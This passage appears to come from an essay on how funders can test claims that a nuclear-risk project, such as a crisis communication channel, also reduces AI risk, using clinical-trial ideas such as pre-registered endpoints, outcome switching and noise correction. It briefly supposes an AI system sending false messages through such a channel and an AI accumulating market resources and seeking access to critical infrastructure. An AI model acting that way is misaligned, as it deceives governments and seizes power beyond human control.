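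Medical researchers face the same problem. A drug may affect survival, pain, sleep and much else, so a company that can claim success on any of these has many chances to succeed by luck. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new drugs, recommends ways to prevent this in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022).

An endpoint is a result that a trial measures. Primary endpoints determine whether the trial has succeeded. Secondary endpoints cover further benefits, and researchers test them formally only after showing an effect on the primary ones. Researchers can use all other endpoints, called exploratory endpoints, to suggest new ideas but generally not to support conclusions.

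A useless drug tested on a single endpoint has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work under the usual standard. If success on any one of several independent endpoints is enough, the chance rises to about 5 percent with two endpoints, 7 percent with three and 22 percent with ten.

Researchers can avoid this by listing the endpoints in order in advance and testing each one only if the one before it succeeded. They can then make a false claim only if the drug passes the test for the first endpoint on the list that it doesn't affect. The chance of that is 2.5 percent however long the list is, so they don't need a stricter standard for each test.

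When researchers test endpoints in a fixed order and the first one fails, they can't claim a benefit on the second, however strong the evidence for it. In an example from the FDA, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has one of 0.001. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the drug did nothing.) The researchers could have claimed the second result if they had planned to divide the permitted chance of error between the two endpoints, which is called the Bonferroni method.

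A nuclear project should be judged first on its nuclear benefit. If a review finds that it does little to reduce nuclear risk, its supporters shouldn't be able to defend it by citing its AI benefit. That benefit may still be real, but people who have just lost their main argument have a strong reason to look for another. They should instead resubmit the project as an AI project, to compete with other AI projects.

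Some funders will only support a project if it has both benefits. The FDA calls endpoints co-primary when a drug has to succeed on all of them. For example, a vaccine against several diseases has to protect against each one. Requiring success on every endpoint doesn't increase the chance of a false success, because there is only one way to succeed, but it makes researchers more likely to miss a drug that works. If a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting each of two real effects, and the two results are independent, it has only a 64 percent chance of detecting both.

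Combining the endpoints into one measure avoids this loss but can mislead. Heart trials often count heart attacks, strokes and deaths together. If a drug mainly prevents the least serious of these, the total will fall and readers may overestimate the drug's benefit. In one kidney trial, 52 percent of first events were a doubling in the level of a substance in the blood, 19 percent were kidney failure and 29 percent were deaths. The FDA therefore wants researchers to report each component as well as the total. Supporters who say that a project reduces "global catastrophic risk" should likewise report its effect on each risk, because its whole effect may be on nuclear war.

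### When people switch outcomes

Naming an endpoint in advance works only if people keep to it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether they do by taking all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and comparing each report with its pre-trial plan.

The researchers had correctly reported 74 of 97 planned primary outcomes (76 percent) and 450 of 818 planned secondary outcomes (55 percent). They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals letters on 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none.

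Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correct if the researchers disclosed the change, because there are often good reasons to change one. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and said so. A funder can likewise let a project change its indicator as long as its staff announce and explain the change.

Switching is common in other samples too. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined results from 89 articles, nearly all on medical research. It estimated that 29 to 37 percent of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50 to 75 percent had one in a secondary outcome, although these figures may include changes that the researchers disclosed. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials from gastroenterology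 and hepatology journals. The most common was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome, which could let them pick the most favourable date.

*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which missing outcomes were associated with negative findings and added outcomes with positive ones. We would expect this pattern if researchers chose outcomes to suit their results.

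Secondary outcomes had a worse record than primary ones both in *COMPare* and in the 89 articles, which is a warning for anyone relying on second benefits. The trials in *COMPare* had about 12 secondary outcomes each, so their authors may just not have had room for them all. But many grants lack the public registers and peer reviewers that medical trials have. A funder could publish the original goal and indicator, then ask an outsider to compare them with the final report. Someone has to do the comparison, because telling peer reviewers what researchers had registered made no clear difference in one trial.

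### Asking people in the second field

A funder can also ask AI specialists to estimate the AI benefit without showing them the supporters' figure. These specialists probably know more about AI risk than nuclear specialists do and have no attachment to the channel. If they saw the figure first, they might adjust it a little instead of making their own estimate. It would be better still to send them descriptions of twenty projects, including some ordinary nuclear projects for which nobody claims an AI benefit. Their average estimate for the ordinary projects would show how much AI benefit to expect from nuclear work in general.

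Well-informed groups can disagree widely. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about a nuclear catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people before 2045, and about a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The table gives the median answers.

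| | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe | 5% | 1% |
| Reduction in that chance if the network exists | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that governments set up the network | 15% | 10% |
| The same chance if funders spend $500 million on the effort | 25% | 18% |

Multiplying these medians together gives a rough estimate of how much spending $500 million on the network would lower the chance of catastrophe. The experts' medians imply a reduction of 0.125 percentage points, about ten times the 0.012 points implied by the superforecasters' medians.

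The experts' answers also lead to a different ranking of projects from the superforecasters'. Williams and colleagues asked about failsafe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways it might use nuclear weapons by accident. By the same rough method, the experts' answers imply that spending $500 million on these reviews would cut the risk by 3 percent of its value, compared with 2.5 percent for the network. The superforecasters' answers imply cuts of 0.3 percent for the reviews and 1.2 percent for the network. If estimates of a project's main benefit vary this much, estimates of its second benefit are unlikely to be more precise.

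This test can fail if AI specialists know little about diplomacy, have read the same reports as the supporters, or see the channel as a rival for funding. One solution is to have nuclear specialists estimate the chance that a message gets through and the other government believes it, and have AI specialists estimate how much harm a believed warning would prevent.

### Comparing the project with specialists

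A claim that a project is among the best for a second goal needs a comparison with projects designed for that goal. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular talks between the two governments about AI risks, drawing on experience with an existing agreement for avoiding military accidents at sea. A funder told that a nuclear crisis channel is one of the best ways to reduce AI risk could start by comparing it with these talks.

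In a note to his essay, Lewis suggests finding further rivals by asking whether the supporters' mechanism is the most important way to serve the second goal, and whether the project is the best way to use that mechanism. For a crisis channel, these questions lead back to two rivals already discussed: testing models before release and cooperation between national AI safety institutes.

Supporters can make this test too easy by choosing a weak rival, as Aldred did when he compared a nuclear fellowship with an unrelated summer internship. The funder can make it too hard by correcting the channel's estimate for errors but not its rivals' estimates, or by choosing a rival that already has all the money it can use.

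The funder can then ask whether AI funders would pay for the whole project. If they would, that is good evidence, because they would be giving up other AI projects. But a refusal isn't decisive. If the channel reduces AI risk a tenth as much as the best AI project does, an AI funder shouldn't pay for all of it, but could reasonably pay up to 10 cents of each dollar. AI funders may also refuse because they are short of money, or because they expect a nuclear funder to pay anyway. So it is better to ask how much they would contribute if the project couldn't go ahead without them.

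Some projects might fail this test in every field and still be worthwhile. Lewis credits Carl Shulman with the point that much of what one cause gains from another probably comes from things like shared infrastructure and expertise on tax or careers. Each field might gain too little from such a service to justify paying for all of it, even if the fields together gain more than it costs.

### Counting harms

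Even the weakest claim, that a project helps, can be false, because the project may do more harm than good. Suppose a crisis channel reduces the damage by one unit in eight of ten AI incidents, but in the other two a misunderstood message causes panic and increases the damage by three units. The benefits total eight units and the harms six, so the net benefit is two units, a quarter of what supporters would report if they counted only the successes.

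A channel for AI incidents could do harm. An AI system or a criminal might send a false message through it. A government might be less careful if it expected to be able to explain an accident afterwards. A warning might also reveal secrets about the sending country's AI systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks whether such a channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

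Indirect harms count too. Aird wondered whether "Slaughterbots", the Future of Life Institute's film about killer drones, might have made the effective altruism movement somewhat less credible to national security officials. Supporters of nuclear work who claim that it improves the movement's reputation should also count the times it damages that reputation.

Critics can misuse this test, because an inventive person can think of a harm for any project. The funder should require the same standard of evidence for harms as for benefits, and should look for harms in the specialist projects too.

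### Redesigning the project for the second goal

We can turn Lewis's point about the unchanging list of recommended animal charities into a test for other projects. If supporters of the crisis channel wouldn't change anything about it even if reducing AI risk were the only reason to build it, we should be more suspicious of their claim that it is among the best projects for several causes.

The test applies the statistics of double winners to different versions of one project. If the channel could take ten forms, and their values for nuclear and AI risk have a correlation of 0.5, there is a 29 percent chance that the same form is best for both. Suppose that people who have worked out the best form for AI say "change nothing" 29 percent of the time, and people who are rationalising say it 90 percent of the time. If someone seemed equally likely to be doing either, hearing "change nothing"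 should raise the probability that they are rationalising from 50 to 76 percent.

A nuclear crisis channel would need many changes to handle AI incidents. The network in the survey by Williams and colleagues connects the leaders of nuclear-armed states. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that existing lines between the two countries have gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience, and that American officials need to reach Chinese officials who understand the technology. Membership might also have to change. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, an AI system built in a third country begins accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to gain access to critical infrastructure. If that country has no nuclear weapons, it would not be on the nuclear network.

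When Ruhl wrote about AI incidents, he described what an AI emergency would involve and called for a hotline to deal with it. We would expect this from someone who had thought about the second goal separately, even though his argument might look like suspicious convergence because he had worked on nuclear hotlines first.

We can also ask how much of the first benefit supporters would give up for the second. Suppose AI work is worth ten times as much as nuclear work. Then raising a project's AI benefit by 2% of what the best AI project achieves is worth a fifth of what the best nuclear project achieves. Someone who uses that weighting to defend a nuclear project should gladly give up a smaller amount of nuclear benefit for that gain. If they refuse, they probably doubt either the weighting or the AI benefit.

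The test has exceptions. The same cuts in nuclear arsenals might be best for both goals, for example, because one physical limit produces both benefits. The drawbacks of redesigning a project may also outweigh the gains. And supporters can pass the test too easily by making superficial changes, such as adding an AI panel to a nuclear conference. Each proposed change should have a reason that an AI specialist would accept.

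### Risks that no trial can test

Drug researchers can give a drug to some patients and not to others, then compare the results. A funder can't test a crisis channel this way, because there are no otherwise identical worlds without one, and we hope never to observe the outcomes that matter most, nuclear war and AI catastrophe. The funder can still borrow the rules about naming goals and reporting changes, but can't calculate a p-value or keep the rate of false claims at 2.5 percent.

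Some important events are also rare in drug trials. The FDA suggests adding them to a combined measure, or making them a secondary endpoint and using a more frequent event as the primary one. Cancer researchers, for example, may use the time until a tumour grows as the primary endpoint and survival as the secondary one. They can later check whether drugs that delay growth also prolong life. For a crisis channel, we can measure how quickly officials answer test messages, but we may never find out whether quick answers prevent catastrophes.

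Trials also usually test a weaker claim than the one we need to assess. A trial that compares a drug with a placebo can show that the drug works, but not that it is among the best treatments. For some vaccine trials, the FDA considers it critical to show an effect of at least some minimum size, which is closer to testing whether the vaccine helps substantially. Even a perfect trial comparing a crisis channel with no channel would therefore not settle whether the channel is among the best projects for a cause.

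### Correcting a noisy estimate

Since the evidence about AI benefits will mostly consist of rough estimates, a funder needs a way to allow for their errors. The standard correction moves each estimate towards the average for similar projects:

$$\text{corrected value} = \text{prior mean} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{estimate} - \text{prior mean})$$

The prior mean is what we would expect for a project of this kind before seeing the estimate. Reliability is the share of the variation in such estimates that comes from real differences between projects:

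$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

If the errors have four times the variance of the true values, the reliability is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The corrected value is then 0.2 times the estimate plus 0.8 times the prior mean. This is the best guess we can make when the true values and errors are both normally distributed and the errors average zero.

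We can estimate reliability by asking two people to assess the same set of projects separately. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their estimates equals the reliability of either one. If both rely on the same mistaken report, they will agree too closely and the correlation will overstate reliability. Averaging independent estimates improves reliability. In this example, averaging four would cut the error variance to a quarter, equal to the variance of the true values, and raise reliability from 0.2 to 0.5.

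The correction accounts for random errors but not for bias. If supporters' estimates are on average 0.04 too high, the funder should subtract 0.04 before using the formula.

### Illustration: the AI benefit of a crisis channel

Suppose a crisis channel is the best available nuclear project, and its supporters claim that its AI share of best is 0.10. AI specialists who assess a range of ordinary nuclear projects find an average AI share of 0.01, and their estimates have a reliability of 0.2. (All these numbers are invented, and the supporters' estimate is assumed to be equally reliable and unbiased.) The corrected share is

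$$0.01 + 0.2 \times (0.10 - 0.01) = 0.028$$

Suppose also that the best AI project is worth ten times as much as the channel's nuclear benefit. If we count the nuclear benefit as 1 and add the two benefits, as in the combined-value test, the supporters' figure gives the channel a total value of 1 + 10 × 0.10 = 2.0. The corrected figure gives 1 + 10 × 0.028 = 1.28. The AI benefit is still worth having, but it adds 28% to the project's value instead of doubling it.

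The correction also makes it harder for a weaker nuclear project to outrank a better one because of a claimed AI benefit. Suppose a second, weaker crisis channel has the same claimed AI share, and its rival is a nuclear project with a nuclear benefit of 1 and no claimed AI benefit. If we correct the claim and give the rival the average share of 0.01, the rival is worth 1.10, and the weaker channel needs a nuclear benefit above 0.82 to outrank it.

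The result depends on the prior mean and the reliability, so the funder should try several values. The table shows the corrected AI share for a claim of 0.10, with the first channel's total value in brackets.

| Prior mean | Reliability 0.2 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.028 (1.28) | 0.055 (1.55) | 0.082 (1.82) |
| 0.05 | 0.060 (1.60) | 0.075 (1.75) | 0.090 (1.90) |

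Estimates this rough may be wrong by a factor of ten rather than by a fixed amount, in which case it is more natural to apply the formula to logarithms. With a typical share of 0.01 and the same reliability, the typical corrected share is about 0.016 and the channel's total is 1.16. In every version, the channel is worth far less than the best AI project, which is worth 10.

### Benefits that are real but hard to measure

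Supporters may object that strict tests favour whatever is easy to measure. A channel might build trust that prevents an AI catastrophe fifteen years later, and no indicator would show it. This objection has some force. The six tests are naming the goal in advance, an independent estimate, comparison with specialists, funding from the second field, counting harms, and redesign. If a good project has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has only a 26 percent chance of passing all six. A funder who required all six passes would then reject most good projects.

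Drug regulators face a similar problem, because trials that must succeed on every co-primary endpoint can miss real effects. Some people have proposed loosening the standard for each endpoint to compensate. The FDA rejects this because it would be harder to tell whether the drug had each effect, and recommends larger trials instead. A funder can't get a larger sample when the outcome is nuclear war, so it makes more sense to use the tests to decide how much credit to give than to treat each one as pass or fail.

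The correction for noise already works this way. When a benefit is hard to measure, the estimate's reliability is low, so the corrected value stays close to the average for similar projects, whether the estimate was high or low. In the illustration, a nuclear project with an estimated AI share of zero would still get credit for 0.008. If supporters have good reasons to think nuclear diplomacy in general does more for AI safety than anyone can measure, they should argue for a higher prior mean. A higher mean would raise the credit for every nuclear diplomacy project, including rivals of the one they favour.

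The correction will still be unfair to exceptional projects. If the channel's true AI share is 0.10, it will get credit for only 0.028. Provisional credit can reduce this problem. The funder gives the corrected credit now, names intermediate results that would make the benefit more likely, and changes the credit as those results arrive or fail to arrive.

According to VOA, Triolo thinks an AI incident channel would first require each government to have a system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for this. A funder could treat these three steps as intermediate results and add a fourth, which is that officials answer unannounced test messages in time.

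Suppose each of the four intermediate results has an 80 percent chance of happening, independently of the others, and the channel has no AI benefit unless all four happen. After the first one happens, the credit should rise from 0.028 to 0.035 (0.028 divided by 0.8). After two it should be 0.044, and after all four 0.068. If any of them clearly fails, the credit should fall to zero. Before the first result is known, the expected credit after it is 0.8 × 0.035, or 0.028, the same as the present credit. If supporters expect every review to raise the credit, either the present credit is too low or the intermediate results are too easy to achieve.

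An intermediate result is evidence of a benefit only if it is less likely when the benefit isn't real. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the channel would work in an AI emergency. Governments might sign an agreement 90 percent of the time if the channel would work and 80 percent if it wouldn't, so a signature should raise the chance only to 22 percent. If officials would answer an unannounced test 80 percent of the time if the channel would work and 20 percent if it wouldn't, an answer should raise the chance to 50 percent. Funders should therefore give more weight to the test than to the signature.

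An AI funder can pay on the same terms. For a $1 million channel with an AI share of 0.028, it could contribute up to $28,000 now and another $7,000 when the first result arrives. The funder should also set a deadline for each result. If the two governments miss the deadline for agreeing on when to notify each other, the channel should lose its AI credit and compete for money on its nuclear benefit alone until they agree.
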